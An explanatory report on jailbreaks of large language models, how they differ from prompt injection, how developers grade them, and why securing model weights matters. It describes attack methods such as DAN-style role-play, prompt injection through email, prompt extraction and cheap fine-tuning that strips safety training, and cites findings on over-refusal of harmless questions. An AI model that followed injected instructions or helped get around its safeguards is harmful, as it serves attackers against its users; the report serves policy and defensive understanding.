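# Jailbreaks of large language models and the control of access to powerful models

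## What does a user of a deployed model get, and what is held back?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly calculating which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. The companies train their models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon, and add automated checks that block others. These and any other measures that limit misuse of a deployed model, meaning one already open to users, are called safeguards. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a deployed model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

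In June 2026, Anthropic took two of the world's most capable models offline because of a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model, to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government learned of this and on June 12 placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a less restricted version for selected partners. The controls required Anthropic to block foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it blocked everyone until the government lifted the controls on June 30.

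The Amazon researchers had added nothing to Fable 5. Whatever they got out of it was already in the model when Anthropic released it. Every subscriber was using a system with the same ability but could not normally get access to that ability, as is usual with powerful models.

### Weights, and who holds them

A model's weights are its learned numbers, and even a small model has billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers gradually until the model's output is useful, and they hold everything the model has learned. The weights are stored as computer files. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model and alter it by training it further.

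Most users don't have access to the model's weights. They use a hosted service, where the company keeps the weights on computers it controls. The user sends text through a website, an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests) and gets text back. The company can see each request, quickly tighten its checks, or close the user's account.

Anyone can download the weights of open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. Users run these models on machines they choose, so the developer has no accounts to close or logs to read. Automated checks are still possible, but the user decides whether to install them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, therefore expects open-weight providers to follow different practices from companies that serve a model through an API, according to its survey of safeguards, *Frontier Mitigations*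 (2025).

The first thing a hosted service holds back is the model itself. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, the company encrypts Astra's checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and restricts which of its own staff and systems can reach them.

### The path of a request

When a programmer pastes code into a hosted model and asks whether it contains a security flaw, the question passes through several programs, although the user seems to be talking to only one. Any of these programs can change the response.

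Two people can type the same prompt into the same product and get different answers solely because of their accounts. OpenAI applies stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders and sexual content when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar adjustment for accounts the company assesses as higher risk, for which the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests.

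The service then puts a system prompt in front of the programmer's message. The company or whoever built the app writes this text to set out the model's role, its tone and some rules, so some of what looks like the model's character comes from these instructions. The model takes in the system prompt and the user's message as one long run of text, so it has to learn from training which part takes priority. OpenAI trains its models to put system and developer instructions above the user's, and tests whether users can override them. Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not count tricks that reveal them as a cybersecurity risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the safety instructions in the system prompt on its consumer site improved the model's handling of harmful requests, both in single exchanges and in longer conversations.

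The next step is a check on the request. For cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 has a light detector that screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a classifier, a smaller automated system that decides whether to block it. The name "input check" is slightly misleading, because the detector uses the model's internal calculations, which exist only once the model has begun processing the text.

If nothing blocks the request, the model writes a reply. The reply may be a refusal, which the model generates with the same weights and in the same way as any other text. Classifiers also check what the model writes, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that some can do this while the model is still writing and stop the reply partway through.

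When a request to Fable 5.1 is blocked, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers instead on most of Anthropic's interfaces. Anthropic found that its classifiers fired consistently across all of its tests of hacking ability, and concluded that Fable 5.1 users get almost exactly the performance of Opus 4.8 on such tasks.

Last, the company keeps a record of conversations. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, his review of the June release, that Fable users had to accept 30 days of data retention. Companies keep logs because some misuse becomes apparent only later, when an analyst looks across many conversations that were each unremarkable. Human reviewers may also read what the automated systems flag. Users give up some privacy under both practices, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes. A pattern of worrying requests can also lead the company to treat an account as higher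 risk when handling its later requests.

A programmer may find it hard to tell whether a classifier blocked a request or the model itself refused it, because both look like a refusal by the product. Anthropic says that users experience an overcautious classifier as a model refusing reasonable requests. The difference matters a great deal to someone trying to get past the safeguards, who may have to defeat both.

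### Why a refused ability is usually still there

Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents and picks up most of its knowledge, including languages, programming, chemistry and legal practice. The pretrained model has broad abilities and no particular disposition to withhold any of them. In the second stage, called post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant. They have it imitate examples of good answers, including refusals, and then reward the kinds of reply that human raters prefer, or that another AI system prefers when it judges by a set of written principles. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

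Safety training adjusts a model's weights until the model refuses certain kinds of questions it used to answer, but most of what made those answers possible, such as its knowledge of chemistry, remains. According to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members do this training themselves, current methods "modify surface-level behaviors without altering underlying model capabilities."

Research on open-weight models provides direct evidence that a model can refuse a question even when it knows the answer, which otherwise has to be inferred. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) put questions about the cultures of 16 countries to 26 models. Those that had been through post-training refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones, while models fresh from pretraining almost never refused. In one group of cases, the model refused although its internal scores for the possible answers matched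 the human data, so it had the knowledge but did not give it. In two model families, the gap between sensitive and harmless questions widened with each further stage of post-training. Model size made no detectable difference. The study covers opinions and customs, not weapons, and it also found questions that models answered freely but on which they got people's views or customs wrong.

The developers' own testing takes the point for granted. When Anthropic wanted to know how much Mythos 5.1 could help someone make a biological weapon, refusals dragged the scores down. For several of the tests it therefore used an earlier "helpful-only" version without the harmlessness safeguards. That would be pointless if safety training had removed the ability. (Even the helpful-only version occasionally refused, on a small fraction of tasks, so the disposition to decline is not something a developer can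 switch off cleanly either.)

"Mostly" and "usually" are needed here for two reasons. First, post-training also builds ability. OpenAI's reasoning models, for example, learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes through reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward that follows pretraining. Second, training a model to refuse can reduce its other abilities. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma to refuse both questions they could not answer and questions they should not answer. When the safety training came first, the models refused harmful requests reliably but scored much lower on general ability and factual accuracy. When it came second, they kept their scores on both. The study suggests that safety training followed by training to admit ignorance can suppress answering in general.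 Lower scores like these don't show whether a model has lost an ability or only stopped displaying it.

Developers filter some dangerous knowledge out of the training data. But the facts about viruses that would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous also help others make vaccines, and the Frontier Model Forum judges that removing all such material would severely degrade a model's usefulness in science, medicine and security. Companies therefore leave the ability in the model and try to control its use.

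### Ability, willingness and permission

Three questions about a model are easy to confuse: what it can do, what it will do when asked, and what a particular user is allowed to get from it.

A model's ability is what its weights can produce under favourable conditions. Its willingness is how it responds as trained and prompted, without implying anything about wants or intentions. Permission is what the company decides to allow, and the company implements that decision through accounts, checks and sometimes a separately trained version of the model.

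Published figures nearly always describe only one of these. OpenAI's charts of Astra's hacking ability show how the model performs with Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defenders, not how it performs for ordinary customers. Anthropic likewise reports cybersecurity results for Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off. Such scores are therefore a poor guide to what subscribers can do. When OpenAI measures how safely Astra answers difficult requests, however, it removes the surrounding checks to see the model's trained behaviour alone.

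The distinction matters most where knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both harmless and harmful ends. Cybersecurity is the standard example because, as OpenAI puts it, attack and defence often rely on the same underlying knowledge.

 Both sides look for the same flaws with the same methods, and part ways only once they have found one.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". It could come from a defender who wants to repair the flaws before anyone exploits them, or from an attacker who has copied someone else's code and wants to break in. The wording and the correct answer are the same in both cases, and the word "my" doesn't prove that the code belongs to the user. As Anthropic says, legitimate work of this sort differs from harmful work in who is doing it and under what authorisation, and neither fact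 is in the text of the request.

A company that judges a request by its text alone has to serve both people or turn both away. Turning both away hinders defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many of them were facing high refusal rates from the leading models. Serving both is sometimes acceptable. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, but Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt the next steps, such as confirming that a flaw is exploitable, unless the user has been through verification.

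Trusted access is the practice of giving a capability only to approved users or organisations. Verifying them provides information that the text of a request lacks. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual researcher shows a government-issued photo ID and describes the work, while a company that wants help with offensive testing has to supply much more. Extortion and denial-of-service attacks, among other uses, remain forbidden to everyone.

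OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares what users get at three levels of access. In one example, a user asks for a working demonstration of an already published flaw in a piece of web software. Defenders use such demonstrations to test whether a repair holds. At the default level, the system flags the chat, or the model declines and offers something safer, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. For an approved defender, the model writes the demonstration but won't try it on a live website. Only GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a variant for a smaller group under stronger verification, will do that. OpenAI chose these examples, so they illustrate how the levels should work but are little evidence of how reliably they do. OpenAI trained GPT‑5.5‑Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more able than GPT‑5.5, so the levels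 differ in what the model is permitted to do and hardly at all in its ability.

Anthropic tells approved users that they may still meet refusals and blocks on work their tier allows. The opposite failure, in which a model helps someone who lacks permission, is more dangerous. An attacker whom no company would approve can still claim to be a defender, and a model that has only his words to go on may believe him. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5.

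## What counts as a jailbreak?

The word "jailbreak" comes from mobile phones. Early iPhones, which Apple began selling in 2007, ran only software that Apple allowed. Hobbyists found ways to remove the restriction and called this jailbreaking. Physea Labs' *What is an LLM jailbreak* (2026), a short explanatory page, traces the language-model sense to the phone sense and notes that jailbreaking a model doesn't require breaking into a server.

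The meaning of "jailbreak" changed considerably when the term moved from phones to language models. People who jailbreak a phone alter the software on a device they own, whereas jailbreaking ChatGPT leaves the model's weights on OpenAI's computers unchanged. The next user meets the same refusals, and the effect usually ends with the conversation.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within weeks users were trading prompts that told it to play a character with no rules. The best-known character was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) explains that such prompts exploit how easily models adopt roles, by assigning one that conflicts with what the developer intended. Developers updated their models to resist the popular prompts, and users wrote new ones. The word "jailbreak" now also covers prompts that involve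 no role-play. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, for example, includes strings of nonsense text found by automated search.

### Four definitions

MITRE, an American non-profit, catalogues attack techniques for security teams. Its entry *LLM Jailbreak* (AML.T0054) defines a jailbreak as an attacker inducing a model to "ignore, circumvent, or override" its safety behaviour and so produce something it should withhold. The attacker may do this by prompting the model or by changing its weights or safety mechanisms. A jailbroken model that works as an agent, meaning that it can use software tools, may also take actions for the attacker.

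Vassilev and colleagues wrote report AI 100-2 for NIST, the US standards agency, to give the field a common vocabulary. They define a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's main user and works only by sending it queries. Their glossary has a separate entry, "fine-tuning circumvention", for retraining a model to remove its refusals.

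Anthropic gave the shortest definition on June 30, 2026, calling jailbreaks "techniques that bypass a model's safeguards". In July, when it published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, it described them more narrowly as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model" to get past its safeguards.

Academic papers usually define a jailbreak by what the prompt attempts, whether or not it works. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies, defines a jailbreak as a prompt that attempts to violate a model's guardrails or the order of priority among its instructions. To decide whether an attempt worked, experiments use a judge, typically an automated one, to score each output, so in practice the judge's scoring determines which jailbreaks count as successful.

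| Definition | Must the bypass succeed? | Does retraining the model count? | Must the output be harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | Yes | Yes | No, anything the model should withhold will do |
| Vassilev and colleagues, for NIST | No, intent is enough | No | No, anything restricted will do |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Hong and colleagues | Not for the prompt to count as a jailbreak | Yes, as one type of jailbreak attack | Yes, for the judge to score a success |

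If a jailbreak is defined by intent, a prompt that every model refuses still counts as one. This definition is convenient for researchers because they want to report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that get past the safeguards. It is less useful to companies and governments, which don't need to respond to a prompt that doesn't work.

This report defines a jailbreak as an input that gets a deployed model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The definition covers only inputs, as NIST's does, and requires success, as Anthropic's and MITRE's do. A prompt that fails is an attempted jailbreak.

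### A system, a rule, an input and an output

A jailbreak requires a model that someone has deployed with safeguards. Anthropic's testers were not jailbreaking a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 when they asked it about biological weapons, because Anthropic had left those safeguards out. An open-weight model on a laptop can be jailbroken, because its safety training is in the weights and the user can try to get past it by typing, as with a hosted model. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, stresses that a jailbreak needs only the prompt interface that every user has, not access to the weights, the training data or the system's internals.

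A jailbreak also requires a rule to break, and the developer decides how strict that rule is. According to Anthropic, the less capable models Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the software vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, adds that other public models needed no bypass to do so. Whether getting the same answer counts as a jailbreak therefore depends on which model gives it. Other things being equal, the developer with the strictest rules will have the most jailbreaks reported against its models.

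A jailbreak may use one message or many. MLCommons has so far worked only on single-message attacks, which are easier to test in a repeatable way. MITRE also lists conversations that start out harmless and escalate gradually.

The phrase "meant to prevent", which describes the output, has two readings. It could cover everything a developer has deliberately set its safeguards to block, or only the harm that led it to build them. The two readings give different answers when a developer blocks harmless requests on purpose, as Anthropic does. The wider reading is better for deciding whether something is a jailbreak, because an outsider can test whether a system normally blocks a kind of request but has to take the developer's word for which harms it had in mind. How much harm a jailbreak can do is then used to judge its severity.

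### Prompt injection

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, a term the programmer Simon Willison coined in September 2022. In *Prompt injection*, a collection of his blog posts, Willison (2025) defines it as an attack on an application built on a language model that works by joining untrusted text to a trusted prompt written by the application's developer. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into, say, a web form, and the website runs them as if they were its own. Willison argues that an attack is not prompt injection unless it joins trusted and untrusted text. He uses "jailbreaking" to mean attempts to subvert the safety filters built into the model itself.

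His favourite example is a personal assistant that can read and send email. A stranger sends the owner a message containing an instruction to find the latest sales figures and forward them to the stranger's address. The assistant reads the message during an ordinary task and may carry out the instruction, because everything reaches the model as text and it can mistake the stranger's words for the owner's. The owner is the victim, and the request is wrong only because a stranger made it, since forwarding sales figures is the sort of job the assistant exists to do. In a typical jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker and asks for something the safeguards forbid.

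For some years, several authorities have classified jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. Willison wrote in his January 2024 note *Adversarial Machine Learning* that the previous edition of the NIST report had misclassified it in this way. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues make "direct prompting attack" the broad category and put jailbreaks in it. They reserve "direct prompt injection" for cases where the user's instructions are added to more trusted ones, such as a system prompt. But they don't apply the scheme consistently. Their glossary allows only the main user to carry out a jailbreak, yet their chapter on indirect injection, where the text comes from a third party, also describes attackers using one.

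Others have also come to distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* says a public discussion involving Willison and other researchers changed its author's mind. But OWASP, which maintains a standard list of security risks for applications built on language models, still treats jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection, according to Physea Labs.

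Willison is right that these are different attacks, but his test does not always separate them. On a hosted service, some of the safety rules are in the system prompt, so a user who overrides them has both injected a prompt and jailbroken the model. Willison acknowledges this overlap. Blue41, a security team at the Belgian university KU Leuven, puts the distinction more neatly by describing jailbreaking as the attacker's goal and prompt injection as one possible means to it.

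On that view, an attack can be a prompt injection, a jailbreak, or both. In another of Willison's examples, a user tells a translation app to write a poem about pirates instead, and the app does so. This is prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because no safeguard against misuse has failed. Hong and colleagues would probably call it a jailbreak, since the user's instruction overrode one with higher priority. If a hidden instruction in an email gets an agent to write malicious software that its safeguards would normally block, the attack is both.

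This confusion can lead companies to buy the wrong protection. Willison warns that a "prompt injection" detector trained on jailbreaks may stop requests for dangerous recipes but let the email about the sales figures through. In the same post, from March 2024, he called prompt injection by far the more serious problem. At the time, the usual harm from a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot, and he doubted that he had heard of any real crime that depended on one. That ranking is now out of date. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts.

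### Leaks, misses and useless answers

In June 2026 a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 and published what appeared to be its system prompt, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported. MITRE includes information about the system among the possible goals of a jailbreak, but Vassilev and colleagues treat the leak of a system prompt as a separate attack, prompt extraction, whose harm is the loss of a secret. Some companies regard their prompts as trade secrets, though in some tests a small fixed set of queries extracted more than 60% of the prompts. Anthropic publishes its own and puts leaks of system prompts outside its grading scale. A leaked system prompt does not help anyone with a weapon or a cyberattack, so a leak is not a jailbreak in the sense used here, even if the prompt later helps someone write a jailbreak.

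Plain requests that get past the safeguards are harder to classify. A user asks for something forbidden, without role-play or disguise, and the safeguards fail to recognise it. Anthropic distinguishes these misses, in which a classifier overlooks dangerous content, from deliberate jailbreaks, in which a user prompts the model in an unusual way to trick the classifier. The July definition makes the same distinction with the phrase "unusual ways of prompting".

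The definition used here depends only on the result, so a plain request for something forbidden is a jailbreak if the model complies. "Jailbreak" therefore describes the input and implies nothing about the motives of whoever typed it. A narrower definition, which required the input to be unusual or ingenious, would have some merit, because an honest programmer who gets a forbidden answer by accident hasn't set out to jailbreak anything. But there is no clear standard for what counts as unusual, and under a test of ingenuity, a developer would have fewer jailbreaks the easier its safeguards were to get past.

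A plain request can also succeed because the safeguards were never meant to stop it, in which case it is not a jailbreak. Much of the argument over Fable 5 was about whether this had happened. Anthropic said that the reported technique "essentially consists of asking the model to read a specific codebase" and fix any flaws, and Willison (2026) approvingly quoted a commentary's claim that a request to fix bugs "is not a guardrail bypass". But Anthropic later said that the technique did give access to a task that Fable 5's safeguards blocked out of caution.

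The reverse error is a false positive, in which a safeguard blocks a harmless request. Willison gives the example of a question about how to "kill" processes on a server, where "kill" just means stopping a program. The block is not a jailbreak, because the user gets nothing. But users tend to rephrase a blocked request and try again, and if the second version goes through, they have got past a safeguard.

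Whether rewording a blocked request counts as a jailbreak depends on whether the developer intended the block. In July 2026 Anthropic published lists of what its cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5 should and should not block. Debugging and repairing known vulnerabilities are listed as benign uses that should not be blocked, so a programmer who rewords a blocked debugging question has only worked around a mistake. Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find is listed as a low-risk use. Anthropic expects to allow many such requests but deliberately blocks a large fraction of them, so rewording one to get it through is a jailbreak, though a trivial one.

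Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on chosen examples, can also remove refusals. MITRE and Hong and colleagues count it as jailbreaking, which is close to the word's older use for phones, since the result is a copy with lasting changes. Fine-tuning falls outside the definition used here because it changes the model's weights rather than only sending the model an input. People still call the altered copies "jailbroken" or "uncensored" models and share them in public online collections.

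Finally, a prompt may get past every safeguard and produce a fluent, confident answer that is no good, because the code doesn't run or the chemistry is wrong. Some automated judges check only whether an answer begins like a refusal, and would count such an answer as a success. Others assess whether the content is harmful. Hong and colleagues had one judge score the same outputs again with a different description of the forbidden behaviour, and the measured success rate changed. They also found that an attack could score low because the model had failed to carry out the disguised request. A reader could easily mistake that low score for a sign of good safeguards.

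Anthropic grades a jailbreak lower if it produces many outputs, only some of which work, and it takes an expert to tell which ones do, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

A jailbreak has to produce a correct answer, but not necessarily an original one. If a user asks for a working attack program and gets a broken one, the attempt has failed, because the model has not done what its safeguards are meant to prevent. If the program works but is no better than one anybody could download, the model has still done the forbidden task. The attempt is then a jailbreak with little or no uplift, the term for how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools. Testers often can't tell a wrong answer from a right one without expert help, particularly on weapons, where few would want to test the instructions.

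### Minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks

When Anthropic restored Fable 5 at the end of June 2026, it published a diagram that sorts jailbreaks into three grades. The diagram places cybersecurity requests along a line from clearly benign through ambiguous to clearly harmful. A request to look for vulnerabilities is ambiguous, for example, while a request to build a chain of exploits (programs that take advantage of vulnerabilities) is clearly harmful. The classifiers block everything beyond a certain point on the line.

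Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this range of requests the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to avoid being blocked, which annoys users but makes harmful requests less likely to get through. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than in any earlier launch.

A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifiers only if the request falls in the safety margin or, sometimes, in the ambiguous range. It does not give access to the core of harmful behaviour. In Anthropic's view, all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by June 30 were minor.

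A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behaviour within that core. Anthropic rates such jailbreaks as typically of low to moderate severity, since an attacker usually needs more than one kind of help. That seems reasonable for a cyberattack in several stages, but less so where a single answer could do great damage. Anthropic's July draft therefore allows a higher grade for a narrow technique with a severe enough result, such as a new and critical vulnerability in widely used software.

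A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic worries most about this kind because the attacker doesn't have to find a new trick for every step. According to Anthropic, external and internal testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before its launch without finding one, but the company still thought it likely that universal jailbreaks would be found eventually.

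A "universal" jailbreak does not necessarily work on every topic or every model. The universal jailbreaks that Anthropic had in mind for Fable 5 would unblock a wide range of hacking tasks, but would not have to work for questions about biological weapons. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack universal if it works across many separate queries, and transferable if it also works on models other than the one it was found on.

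The three grades depend on two things: how dangerous the output is, which separates minor from narrow harmful jailbreaks, and how much the technique unblocks, which separates narrow harmful from universal ones. The diagram doesn't include a technique that unblocks the whole safety margin and nothing beyond it. On June 12, Anthropic had distinguished only universal jailbreaks from non-universal ones. It added the separate grade for minor jailbreaks with the diagram eighteen days later, after the dispute with the government. The distinction is still useful, but a jailbreak's grade depends on where harmful behaviour begins, which Anthropic also decides on this diagram.

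### What a narrower or broader definition would change

Anthropic has also used a much narrower definition than the one it published. When Pliny announced the jailbreak of Fable 5, a company spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities, such as developing biological weapons or sophisticated cyberattacks. The spokesperson did not count coaxing a model to continue after it has refused in conversation, because nearly all language models have this weakness and the separate classifiers keep working. Anthropic had reviewed Pliny's examples and concluded that some did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Bruce Schneier (2026) used the word without these restrictions in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*.

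The spokesperson's standard excludes minor jailbreaks, and by that standard Fable 5 had not been jailbroken as of June 30. The standard has the advantage of reserving the word for events that call for a response. But it would also let a developer truthfully announce that nobody had jailbroken its model while users were routinely getting around its refusals. Safety training is one of the safeguards, and may be the only one for an open-weight model, so if the definition ignored it, no attack on many models would count as a jailbreak.

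Under MITRE's broader definition, by contrast, anyone who downloads an open-weight model and trains away its refusals has jailbroken it. A security team that only wants to know whether a model will still refuse has good reason to count both methods. But the defences against them have little in common. A company can respond to a jailbreak of its hosted model by retraining a classifier, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but that classifier has no effect on an altered copy on someone else's computer.

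## How does a jailbreak differ from obtaining the model's weights?

The Amazon researchers who jailbroke Fable 5 obtained some software vulnerabilities, whereas copying the weights would have given them the model itself.

A jailbreak of a hosted model works one request at a time, and only until the company closes the account or blocks the technique, while a copy of the weights has neither limit.

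| | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Stolen copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain? | Some answers or actions that the safeguards should have blocked | The whole model, to run and alter |
| What skill and money does it take? | Anything from one reworded question to months of expert work | Enough to defeat the developer's security, then hardware to run the model |
| How likely is detection? | The company sees every request and may notice at once, later or never | The theft may set off an alarm, but the developer can't see how the thief uses the copy |
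| Can the developer reverse it? | It can block the technique, but can't take back answers already given | No |
| Who must defend? | The teams that train the model and run its classifiers and accounts | Security staff, data centres and chip suppliers, with government help against foreign states |

When someone needs only one dangerous answer, a jailbreak can be almost as useful as the weights. If a jailbreak produces a working attack program, closing the account a minute later doesn't help the victim. The weights matter more to someone who needs thousands of answers or wants to build the model into their own system.

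Using a stolen model costs far less than making one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Besides the weights and computing power, a thief needs only the model's architecture (the structure that the weights fit into), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

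### Why safety training does not bind whoever holds the weights

A freshly stolen model still has its safety training, so it would probably refuse to help a thief with a biological weapon. But it comes without the classifiers, account rules and logs that surround the hosted model.

But whoever holds the weights can also undo that training. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) examined three methods of safety training, using synthetic data built to imitate unsafe requests. All three methods changed the weights only minimally. The changes pushed only unsafe requests towards the "null space" of certain layers, which is the set of inputs for which a layer outputs zero. This helps explain why a little further training can make the model answer unsafe requests again.

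Several groups have measured how little money and computing it takes to remove a model's safety training once someone has its weights. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid the safety training of all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat with one graphics processor and less than $200. Meta had invested heavily in making these models safe, and the largest has 70 billion weights. A year later the price had fallen to cents, and *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing Llama 3's safeguards in minutes of processor time without making the model perform worse.

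The training data can be tiny, because it only has to make the model willing to answer. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for measuring what open-weight models do without their safeguards, includes 51 training examples, each a harmful request with a compliant answer. If a developer had kept some dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data, a thief would have to teach it to the model, which should be much harder.

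These experiments used open-weight models, most of them far smaller than the best hosted ones. Retraining a stolen frontier model would take more hardware, though still very little compared with what was needed to train it. Lermen and his co-authors were unsure how much harm the models of 2023 could do even without refusals, but they worried about more capable successors.

Researchers have tried to design safeguards that survive retraining, but attackers have mostly defeated them so far. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, earlier work showed that small differences in the training settings were enough to remove safeguards advertised as tamper-resistant. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports a similar result.

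### RAND's five security levels

A developer that wants its safeguards to go on working therefore has to keep the weights from getting out. In 2024, companies had begun to promise security in proportion to how dangerous their models were, but there was no common scale for it. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including staff of AI companies and government security specialists, and proposed five security levels. Each describes the attackers that a system can withstand:

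- SL1 can likely stop amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers.
- SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals.
- SL3 can likely stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, of a kind that top states can mount more than 100 times a year.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

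RAND asked for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It judged that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

RAND also listed 38 ways to steal weights. Many are common in ordinary computer crime, such as guessing passwords or exploiting software that nobody has updated. One tool is a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Other methods include bribery, extortion, armed break-in and military takeover. Defending against one kind of attack doesn't protect against the others. For example, encrypting and guarding one copy of the weights doesn't stop an attacker from stealing a second copy that a researcher has left on a less secure machine.

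The experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed sharply about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on no more than a few dozen.

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so a company can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. A two-terabyte file takes about two days to copy at 100 megabits a second, a common home broadband speed, but about six months at one megabit a second. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others said they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

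### Weight security since 2024

RAND's levels are now the usual terms for describing weight security. In 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended levels between SL2 and SL4 for different dangerous capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey of such documents, found commitments on weight security in 11 of them. Some of these commitments are loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer as saying it will adopt measures based on RAND's recommendations "if and when" its models prove proficient at certain threats. The paper gave that developer's framework a score of zero for measurable security thresholds.

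Outsiders have to guess which security level the companies have reached. In *Security*, a talk about data centres and model weights, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts them at about SL3. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a model laboratory with similar limits. Its staff use hardware security keys, and several people must approve access to the most sensitive material, but the laboratory does not try to withstand nation-states or sophisticated insiders.

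According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no one had publicly confirmed a theft of weights from a leading developer as of December 2025. But RAND points to at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and possibly a second, citing reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. The absence of confirmed thefts is also weak evidence of safety, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

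The most ambitious work since then is a draft standard for SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Its technical group includes government specialists and security engineers from AI companies. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an opponent with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

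Under the draft, the model is kept on a network with no outside connections. Within it, the machines that handle the weights are in separate enclosures, and hardware limits how much data can leave each one, to keep the weights from getting out even if every other measure fails. This would be costly. Companies that train a model across several sites might have to carry encrypted disks between them, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible. They also leave open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government involvement, such as classified contracts or new legal powers.

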